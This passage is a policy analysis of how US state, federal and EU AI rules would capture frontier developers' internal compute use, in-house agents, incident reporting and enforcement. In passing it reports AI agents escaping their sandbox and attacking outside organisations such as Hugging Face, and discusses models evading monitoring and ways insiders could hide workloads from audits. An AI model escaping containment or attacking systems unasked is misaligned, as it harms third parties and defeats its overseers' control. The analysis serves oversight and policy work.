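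Some duties apply only after release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to third parties. Separate provisions on internal use apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents its oversight mechanisms. The framework must also explain how they review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house.

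Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. This improves on the EU rules and Biden's order because a company cannot avoid reporting by delaying a launch, and the requirement covers models it never intends to sell.

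Under the revenue test, a company that is funded by investors, trains an enormous model and sells nothing would not have to send the summaries, because it has no revenue, even though it would use all of its models internally. This gap is small for now, because the leading developers earn far more than $500 million a year, but a few of the people most likely to want a secret project could afford to fund one this way.

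A bigger weakness is that the law requires the company to summarise "any" assessments it makes but sets no minimum for how thorough they must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty of this kind gives a company a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the company to follow its own published framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use. But the company writes that framework itself and can choose to commit to little in it.

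### Risk assessments without a compute account

SB 53 uses compute to decide who must report, but it does not require companies to report on their compute. A summary does not have to state how many chips the company gave to in-house agents, what share of its inference was internal, or what the agents were doing. If a company raises the share of its computing that goes to research agents from a quarter to a half and still considers the risk low, it can send the same summary with a new date. OpenAI would not have had to mention its shift of chips away from Astra in August either, unless its risk assessment covered it.

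Assessments have some advantages over raw figures. Staff at an emergency services office would struggle to interpret a table of chip-hours, but they could read a reasoned judgement about what could go wrong. A company also knows things about its models that compute figures don't reveal. But an official who receives only the judgement cannot check it against what the company did. Even a rough breakdown of computing by purpose would give the office something to compare from one quarter to the next.

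The definition of catastrophic risk limits the assessments further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
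- evades the control of its developer or user.

Misuse by insiders fits this list badly. Suppose a chief executive directs a thousand agents to break into a rival's systems. A human is supervising the attack, and the agents are doing what their user wants. One could argue that they have evaded the control of their developer, since the developer is the company and not the chief executive, but the company's lawyers could easily argue the opposite. A plan to gain political power would not count at all if it avoided mass casualties and great damage to property. A company can therefore honestly assess the risk from internal use, as SB 53 defines it, without considering what its own leaders might do with the model.

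### Would California have heard about Hugging Face?

SB 53 separately requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the same office, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

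Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify. They accept that the exclusion for tests may not apply, since the test was for hacking ability and not for deceiving OpenAI, but they doubt that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries shows increased catastrophic risk. That may be too strict, because the law's definition includes autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe, and a model carrying one out unasked is some reason to raise one's estimate of the risk.

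Deception now looks like the harder requirement to meet. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the conference talk, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Küsters' account of the talk, concealment was not the main problem, and parts of the models' reasoning seem to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate. So an agent that breaks out fairly openly while nobody is looking may never trigger a report.

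A report would have contained little in any case. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and state whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena list other details an investigator would want, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier signs. They propose giving agencies the power to investigate and to write more detailed reporting rules.

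### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the design of California's SB 53. Both use training compute to identify the developers they cover and define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. Neither was in force when the agents escaped, because they take effect on 1 January 2027.

The laws differ mostly in timing and supervision. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline is useful if an agent escapes, but only if the escape meets the definition of an incident. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that SB 315 expressly covers development, but that its main disclosures are not required until deployment. The audits and assessments of internal use cover the earlier stages only indirectly.

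Like SB 53, the two newer laws address how a company manages risk. A developer could comply with all three without telling any state how it divided its computing power among training, research agents and customers.

Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict what a state may do with the assessments of internal use it receives. A report of surprising progress in automating AI research could stay with an agency in Illinois even though the federal government is better placed to act on it. The restriction has a purpose, since such a report might help competitors or foreign spies. But a state gains little from collecting a serious warning it cannot pass on, and national security officials already handle secrets of this kind.

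### What companies have filed so far

A large developer on California's default schedule would have sent the Office of Emergency Services three summaries by the start of December 2026. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public therefore cannot check how many companies have filed, how long the summaries are, or whether any summary sent before July mentioned the risk of agents escaping.

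Members of Congress are in much the same position. Rep. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told any government body. His office complained that the reply addressed neither question. Anthropic may have told California something relevant, but the law gives Casar no right to read it.

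From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require the report to cover the summaries on internal use.

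## How much of a developer's computing would these rules reveal?

Outsiders cannot read the summaries that companies send to California or their confidential answers to the BIS survey, so the easiest way to see what the rules reveal is to invent a company and fill in its reports accurately.

### A hypothetical year

Suppose an American company buys a cluster that runs at exactly 10^20 operations per second, the size at which the US reporting duty begins, and keeps it busy for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the cluster performs

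10^20 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 12.6 × 10^26 operations.

The company trains one new model, which it sells in the EU. Its staff also use agents that run on a second model, which the company trained the year before and has never released. Its revenue is above $500 million, so all of SB 53 applies. The split between uses below is invented, and amounts are in units of 10^26 operations.

| Use | Amount | US draft rule | EU cumulative count | California's SB 53 |
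|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 | Requires a notice | Counts | Counts towards the threshold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Requires a notice | Counts | Counts towards the threshold |
| Private synthetic data | 0.5 | Probably not training | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Experiments, each below 10^26 | 2.5 | Too small | Does not count if only humans learn from them | Too small |
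| Evaluations | 0.3 | Not training | Does not count | Does not count |
| In-house agents on the unreleased model | 2.5 | Not training | Does not count | Risk summary, with no compute figure |
| Serving customers | 2.3 | Not training | Does not count | Does not count |
| **Total** | **12.6** | **Runs totalling 4.5** | **5.0** | **No figure reported** |

The EU figure is 5.0 × 10^26. The other 7.6 × 10^26, about 60 per cent of the year's compute, does not appear in any compute figure, and it includes everything the in-house agents did. It also includes 2.3 × 10^26 that went to customers, which may not matter to someone worried about insiders. Without that portion, the EU figure still leaves out about half of the computing the company did for itself.

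The AI Office would receive the 5.0 but not the 12.6, so it could not work out that 60 per cent was missing. The European Commission also accepts an error of 30 per cent, so the true figure behind the 5.0 could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5.

BIS would have a slightly better chance of noticing a gap, because it would know the cluster's capacity as well as the two large runs. At peak speed the cluster could perform 31.6 × 10^26 operations in a year. If an official guessed that it ran at 30 to 50 per cent of peak, they would estimate the year's work at 9.5 to 15.8 × 10^26 operations. Subtracting 4.5 × 10^26 for the two runs leaves between 5.0 and 11.3 × 10^26 unexplained. That range is 6.3 × 10^26 operations wide, more than twice the agents' entire workload, so the agents could double their computing without the official noticing.

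This assumes that BIS asked how big the runs were. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register, developers only had to identify the runs in their first notice. BIS would have learnt much more about the evaluations, the smallest line in the table, because it had to ask for red-team test results in its follow-up questions.

California would receive no compute figures at all, only the risk summaries, which might discuss the agents at length or barely mention them.

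### If the company never releases the new model

If the company decides from the start to keep the new model for itself, the EU figure probably drops from 5.0 to zero, because most purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market. If it decides this only after notifying the Commission, the Commission already has the estimate.

Using the model for a side task, such as filtering messages to the company's European chatbot, could bring the whole 5.0 back under the rules, even if that task took only a thousandth of the model's computing. If the model is used only to run agents that help build the next product, the AI Office's right to the figure depends on whether that work is "essential" to a product, which is unsettled.

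The US notice would not change, since the draft covers any training run above the threshold and does not mention release. In California, the developer would no longer have to provide a transparency report on the new model but would still have to provide the summaries on internal use.

### If the company splits the work

The company could divide pre-training into four stages of 0.75 and reinforcement learning into two. The EU and Californian totals would stay the same. The US draft is unclear on whether such stages count as one run or several, so the company could treat them as six runs, none of which exceeds 10^26 or requires a notice.

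This would not hide much in the first year, because buying the cluster requires its own notice, and any notice lets BIS ask about all training, whatever its size. It would hide more in later years, when the company has no new cluster to report.

The rules may also reveal less about a developer that rents its computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The draft covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and it is unclear whether renting counts as any of these. If only the cloud provider has to report, BIS will learn about the chips from a company that may know little about the jobs run on them, and the developer running those jobs will report nothing.

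If the company instead split the work into six separate models, each with its own pre-training run of 0.75 × 10^26 operations, all six would fall below the American and Californian thresholds, though SB 53 would still cover the company if it had ever trained a model above the Californian one. All six would be far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the company would send the Commission six notices if it planned to sell them all.

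Those six figures would add up to more than the company's total. If all six models train on the same private synthetic data, the guidelines seem to require the company to count the full 0.5 used to generate that data toward each model. Each model's figure is then 1.25, and the six add up to 7.5, although the company used only 5.0. The rule makes sense for judging how capable a single model might be, but an official could not work out how much computing the company did by adding up the notices.

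### If the agents' work becomes training data

In-house agents produce a lot of text, including code, plans and records of how they solved problems. If the company trains the new model on some of this text, it becomes private synthetic data, and the EU count includes the compute used to generate such data.

It is unclear how much of the agents' 2.5 this adds to the EU figure. Suppose the company keeps the best 5 per cent of the records for training. If the rest is "discarded data", like the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, all 2.5 counts and the EU figure rises to 7.5. If the rest is ordinary work that was never meant as training data, only about 0.13 counts and the figure is 5.1.

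The second answer seems more sensible, because the company in that example generates every sample as possible training data, whereas these agents were writing code that the company wanted anyway. Recital 111 of the Act, which the guidelines quote, also refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". But the Commission's general rule covers computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, whatever the company intended, and an official could reasonably use it to ask the company to count more. If the official also read the exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" literally, and agents had run the experiments, the EU figure for the same year of computing could reach 10.0 instead of 5.1. The difference would depend on how one reads two short passages in a non-binding document.

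Under any of these readings, the US draft would not count the agents' work, because their model was not learning while it worked. California's law probably would not count it either, since it counts training and later modifications of a model and does not mention generating data.

If the company saves the records for next year's model, this year's agent compute goes into next year's EU figure. The AI Office would then learn about it a year late, as part of the total for a different model.

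### How real developers divide their compute

The invented split overstates how much the reporting rules would reveal. Published estimates in the table below suggest that real developers spend a much smaller share of their research and development (R&D) compute on final training runs. The first two percentage columns divide each company's compute spending between R&D and serving customers. The last column gives final runs as a share of R&D compute.

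| Company and period | R&D | Serving customers | Final runs, as share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Under a third | No estimate |

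Epoch AI based its 2024 figures for OpenAI on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the full research cost to $2 billion and total R&D compute to $5 billion. The documents included projections for the last quarter and probably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

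Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from outside evidence, including satellite images of a datacentre. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either end, but this uncertainty makes the 9.6 per cent figure much less precise than it looks.

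The Anthropic figures for 2025 are also rough, and Epoch AI calls them "somewhat speculative". It took the training cost of $4.1 billion from press reports and estimated inference at $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue. This estimate treats the whole cost of serving customers as compute, which probably overstates inference a little. The 2026 row comes from the stock market filing that Downing reported.

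MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, provide firmer totals because they had to publish accounts when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those accounts with the estimated cost of models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's research some months before releasing it. The final-run shares cover a full year, and the other two columns cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai.

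In the invented year, pre-training and reinforcement learning take 44 per cent of R&D compute, about twice the highest of these estimates. In 2024, final runs got about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending. If every dollar bought the same number of operations, that share of the invented year's 12.6 × 10^26 operations would be 0.9 × 10^26 for all the final runs together, and the US draft rule would not have required a notice for any of them. Final runs probably get more operations per dollar than other work. If they get twice as many, their total rises to about 1.7 × 10^26, spread over several models.

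The EU figure would be higher than that, because some of OpenAI's other R&D spending went on synthetic data. Even if including synthetic data doubled the figure to 3.4, it would still omit nearly three-quarters of the computing, compared with 60 per cent in the invented year.

Because the American threshold is fixed, though, it would reveal more of a company's research as its fleet grew. The cluster in the example has about 101,000 H100s, counted at their ordinary 16-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet was close to that size at the end of 2023, equivalent to 103,000 H100s, and had reached about 1.7 million by the end of 2025. A fleet of 1.7 million, also running at 40 per cent of peak, performs 10^26 operations in less than two days, so many experiments would now be big enough to need a notice. The notices would still not cover in-house agents, however many chips they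 used.

None of these estimates lists in-house agents separately, so the 2.5 in the example is a guess, and any real figure would go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders. A use that started at 1 per cent of a fixed amount of compute and doubled monthly would reach 32 per cent in five months. That growth cannot last, but an annual average would hide most of the change.

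### The missing fields

To disclose internal workloads, a report would need four things that the compute figures in the US and EU schemes lack:

- **A total for the period:** chip-hours available, used and idle, on every cluster the company owns or rents.
- **Totals by purpose:** the seven uses in the first table would be a reasonable start.
- **Totals by model:** these should cover unreleased models, and list versions without the usual refusals separately.
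- **Totals by authorising person:** the human who approved each job, including jobs that an agent started.

Companies could probably produce much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) goes further and proposes that each company log every workload with its type, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. The company would publish totals from the log so outsiders could check whether it had moved computing away from making models more capable.

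Chip-hours are a better basis than operations because inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training. If the agents in the example ran at 20 per cent of peak instead of 40, their 2.5 × 10^26 operations would occupy the whole cluster for 145 days instead of 72, but a report in operations would show no difference. Reporting operations as well would still help, since a job with many chip-hours and few operations may be badly run or mislabelled.

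Totals by purpose would show large changes, such as a company doubling the share of its chips that work on research, but would do little to expose a small group of insiders. Suppose an executive takes 1 per cent of the year's compute, about 1,000 H100s running all year, for a private project. If the executive labels the work as experiments, the reported figure for experiments would rise from 2.5 to 2.6, and nobody would question it.

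The other two fields make the project easier to find, especially in combination. If the project uses a version of the model without refusals, that version may go from almost no use to heavy use. An executive who normally approves very few jobs would suddenly be responsible for 1,000 chips. The project is a tiny share of the company's computing but a large share of the computing one person authorises, so the report should show how the fields overlap, such as by listing how much computing each person authorised on each unreleased model.

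The person who authorised a workload needs a separate field because the "user" in a log may not be a person. In Dean and Larsen's sample entries, some users look like staff names, but the user listed for internal inference is an access key. A key shows which account ran the agents but not who decided to run them, and one agent may start hundreds of others under the same key.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic log. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, which may well be good enough for checking whether a whole company has slowed down. But in the example, 6 per cent is 0.76 × 10^26 operations, six times what the executive took.

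An executive could also record the jobs under several other people's names. One inexpensive defence is to send all employees a regular statement of the computing recorded under their names and ask them to confirm it. An engineer who had approved 20 chips and found 200 on the statement would have reason to ask questions. This would not help if the engineer were part of the scheme, but the executive would then need more people to keep the secret.

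## What happens when a company does not report, or reports falsely?

Maximum fines range from $10,000 under the US Defense Production Act to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover under the EU AI Act. There is no public record of any authority imposing a penalty over a compute report, but authorities have had few opportunities to impose one. BIS completed only one survey before President Trump revoked the US order, California does not ask for compute figures, and the EU could not fine model developers until August 2026. An authority would also struggle to detect a false report, because the company itself supplies the figures.

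### The penalties on paper

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Wilfully refusing a demand for information | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the duties on models, ignoring a request for information, or giving false or incomplete answers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
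| California's SB 53 | Failing to send a required document or incident report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Failing to report, or making false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A general federal sentencing statute raises the Defense Production Act's maximum fine for organisations to $200,000, or to twice any gain or loss from the offence if that is larger. That is still very little for a leading developer. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent, as is the separate federal crime of knowingly giving the government false information, which is punishable by up to five years in prison. If a company defies a subpoena under section 705, the government can also ask a federal judge to order it to comply.

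In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers are subject to it. A false statement about risk is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure comes to about $109 million a day. At that rate, the company spends the equivalent of California's maximum penalty every 13 minutes. A 3 per cent EU fine based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion would be $135 million, or about 30 hours of that spending. The AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the limit lags behind the current size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. For a developer with turnover below €500 million, including one with no revenue, the limit is €15 million.

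Fines on companies also do little to deter insiders. If an executive hides a private project in a compute report, the shareholders pay the fine. Of the four laws in the table, only the Defense Production Act allows prison sentences for individuals.

### From a question to a fine

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through the AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), lists them as requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and fines.

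*Article 91*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, describes the Commission's power to request the documentation a company has to keep, including the compute figure, and anything else needed to judge whether the company is complying. Each request must state a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers can answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

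If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model classed as posing systemic risk to investigate a risk at EU level, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lets officials request access to a model's weights, its source code, and the infrastructure that hosts it, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. They can also request every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Officials can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the officials were doing, which would be useful if the people under suspicion could read the logs.

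The Commission can then ask the company to meet its documentation duties, reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 93* also allows the Commission to accept a company's commitments to reduce a risk and make them binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation permits interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before a formal case opens. These powers are strong against a product on the market, but a recall would not affect a model that only the developer's staff use.

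The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it must first share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its reply. The implementing regulation gives the company at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 covers false information in the same clause as unanswered requests, so the clause most naturally applies to false answers to formal requests. A false figure in an unprompted notice under Article 52 would probably still breach the duty to notify and expose the company to the same maximum fine. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a company for misleading officials in an informal conversation. If a company sends no notice, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk once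 it learns of the model.

The unit that would use the new powers has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That might be enough to question a handful of leading developers closely, but the unit also has to test models, follow up incidents and deal with many smaller companies.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents developers of general-purpose models, so he was well placed to know. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed that the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits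 Mätzler's date.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of released models. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

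Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks. Neither he nor Euractiv mentions questions about compute.

Sparing companies that already talk to the Commission from formal requests saves work. But the fines for misleading answers clearly apply to formal requests, so a company that answers only informal questions may face less risk if it misleads the Commission.

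The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, but there companies are legally required to answer. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

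Reports give different dates for the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, probably because there were at least two rounds of requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, explains that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The same article quotes remarks Virkkunen made in Dublin that month, but these match the August questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission has not confirmed whether OpenAI and Anthropic also received the August questions.

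The Commission asked more specific questions about the incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier hinted at stronger measures, telling reporters that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. But Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because many of the duties depend on whether a model is on the EU market.

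On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Such a case would test how far the Act applies to a company's internal activities, but would not settle what happens to a company that misstates its compute.

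### How false answers come to light

The Commission has fined companies for false answers in merger cases. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for saying, when it bought WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Two years after that statement, WhatsApp announced that it would link them. In 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for saying it had no larger offshore wind turbine in development. A third party revealed that General Electric was already offering one to customers.

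Both falsehoods came out because the company had something to sell. An internal workload may never produce anything that outsiders see.

Compute figures are also harder to prove false than a statement about whether a product exists. Within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a company reporting 5.0 × 10^26 operations could leave out 1.5 × 10^26, more than half of what the invented company's in-house agents used in a year. The margin is meant for honest estimates, so a company that deliberately left out a job would be breaking the rules. But an official would need evidence that the omission was deliberate, and the company could blame its assumption about how efficiently its chips ran.

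Comparing the compute figure with the other entries in the company's file would catch careless errors, but a dishonest company can make all the entries agree. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the organisers The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

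A company can hide a workload by leaving it out of its records or by recording it under a false purpose. Checks that catch missing workloads may not catch mislabelled ones.

### Inspecting the records

Large clusters use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips. This software normally logs which account started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An inspector can compare the log with the number of chips. The invented company has about 101,000 H100s, so a year's log should account for about 885 million chip-hours, including idle time. If an executive deleted a project that used 1,000 chips all year from the log, nearly 9 million chip-hours would be missing.

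The executive could list those chips as idle or broken. Working chips draw much more power than idle ones, but the extra electricity would be at most about 1 per cent of the cluster's total. An inspector would probably not notice it on the whole site's electricity bill, though meters on individual racks of machines would show it clearly.

If the executive labels the project as ordinary experiments, the totals add up and the inspector has to look at the jobs themselves. Random sampling makes this more practical than it sounds. Suppose the inspector picks jobs at random, giving each one a chance in proportion to its chip-hours, and asks to see the code, the model and the output. Each pick has a 1 per cent chance of landing on the project, so the chance of hitting it at least once in 300 picks is

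1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

An inspector who recognised a false label only half the time would need about 600 picks for the same chance. At two hours each, that is 1,200 hours, or about seven months' work for one person. The AI Office could manage this for a few leading developers, especially if it checked each one only every other year.

The inspector also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A company could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the contents. The regulator could not learn anything about the jobs from the code alone, but the code would no longer match the log if anyone later changed an entry. The hash would not show whether the entries were true when the company recorded them.

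Neither the BIS draft nor the EU scheme provides for routine inspections of company logs. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the stronger basis for such inspections because it covers inspecting books, records and premises. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not allow officials to enter a company's offices and copy its files. EU officials would have to request the logs and argue that they needed them to assess compliance.

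For a model that the Act covers, the AI Office has a fairly good argument for requesting a list of the workloads excluded from the reported compute. The EU total leaves out evaluations and certain research, and an official cannot check whether a company was right to exclude a job without seeing a record of it. The company would probably reply that a sample or a summary was enough. A company with no models on the EU market could refuse altogether.

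### Asking the cloud provider

In January 2024 BIS proposed a separate rule for American cloud providers, which rent computing to other companies. Providers would have had to report to BIS within 15 days when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have identified the customer, given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip, and described how the customer protected the model's weights. BIS had not finished the rule by the time Trump revoked the order that called for it.

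The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have revealed an American developer's internal workloads. It would also have missed most of a foreign developer's internal workloads, because it applied to training but not to agents or other inference.

A broader version could cover all large customers and all their computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so their providers' invoices are a good independent record of how many chips they rented and for how long. An official could use these invoices to catch a company that left a whole cluster, or a month of heavy use, out of its report.

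Invoices would not reveal a mislabelled job, because the provider bills for the machines and usually does not look at what runs on them. This also keeps customers' code and data private. The provider might notice from power use or network traffic that a customer was running one huge training job, but it would have to read what a research agent was doing to tell whether the agent was authorised.

Cloud providers are not always independent of their customers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also develops its own frontier models on its own chips, so a report from its cloud business would be a poor check on its AI researchers.

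### Bringing in auditors

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but whether they could reveal an omitted workload depends on what the auditors examine. If auditors check only that a company followed its published safety framework, they might read its policies, interview staff and review some risk assessments without opening a job log. They would have a reason to check the logs if the framework promised to record every use of unreleased models, but few companies will make that promise voluntarily because it would make their audits harder.

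Financial auditors already check some of this information at developers that publish audited accounts. They check that the company paid for the compute it lists as an expense, which makes it difficult to hide a large rented cluster. They may also check how the company divides compute spending between serving customers and research, because this affects the profit margin that investors see. But they have little reason to ask whether a research job was an experiment or an executive's private project, because the accounts would be the same either way.

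A better audit would start from invoices and chip inventories, match them to the job log, and then sample jobs as an inspector would. An auditor who can work on site and already understands the company's systems might do this more cheaply than a regulator.

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which weakens the audits. Under the EU's implementing regulation, the Commission instead appoints the experts for model evaluations, and it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Workload audits would benefit from the same rule.

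### Hearing from employees

A mislabelled job is easiest to spot for someone who knows its real purpose. An engineer who helped set up a secret project can expose it in one message, without sampling or power meters. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and channels for complaints and for reports from firms that build on others' models.

Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection works through member states' laws, so it offers little to an engineer with an American contract in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work happens.

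The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 mainly cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who notices that 1,000 chips are missing from the log may not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law covers more people, but only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law or given false information.

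SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share those reports with their directors and officers every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. This exception is sensible because the accused person could otherwise learn that a colleague had reported them.

An employee who discovers a secret workload may have nothing illegal to report, because no law in force requires the company to disclose how it divides its compute. Leaving a workload out of a compute report is therefore often lawful. A duty to report internal workloads would help even if officials rarely checked the figures, because the company would have to put a specific statement on record. An engineer who saw that the statement was false could then report a clear violation without proving that the project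 was dangerous.

None of this helps if the executive runs the project entirely with AI agents and no employee sees it.

### How strict should enforcement be?

There is a reasonable case for leniency at first. The rules for counting compute are new, and so ambiguous that the invented company's EU total could nearly double depending on how it read them. Fining it for choosing the lower figure would be unfair, and would encourage other companies to let their lawyers write every answer when the AI Office needs engineers to explain how their systems work. Mätzler describes the approach before August as very cooperative, and with 36 people the AI Office will still depend on companies' help.

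Aviation offers some support for leniency. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system, which has collected well over a million reports. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. A compute regulator could similarly waive fines for companies that promptly correct their own errors, but not for those that deliberately hide a workload.

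Without checks, a reporting duty mainly constrains companies that report honestly. Suppose two developers each double the computing power they give to in-house agents. One reports the increase and gets many questions from officials. The other labels half of the new work as experiments and gets none. Closer scrutiny of disclosures therefore gives companies more reason to leave things out. Insiders who intend to misuse a model have the strongest reason to falsify the report, and they may be the people who sign it.

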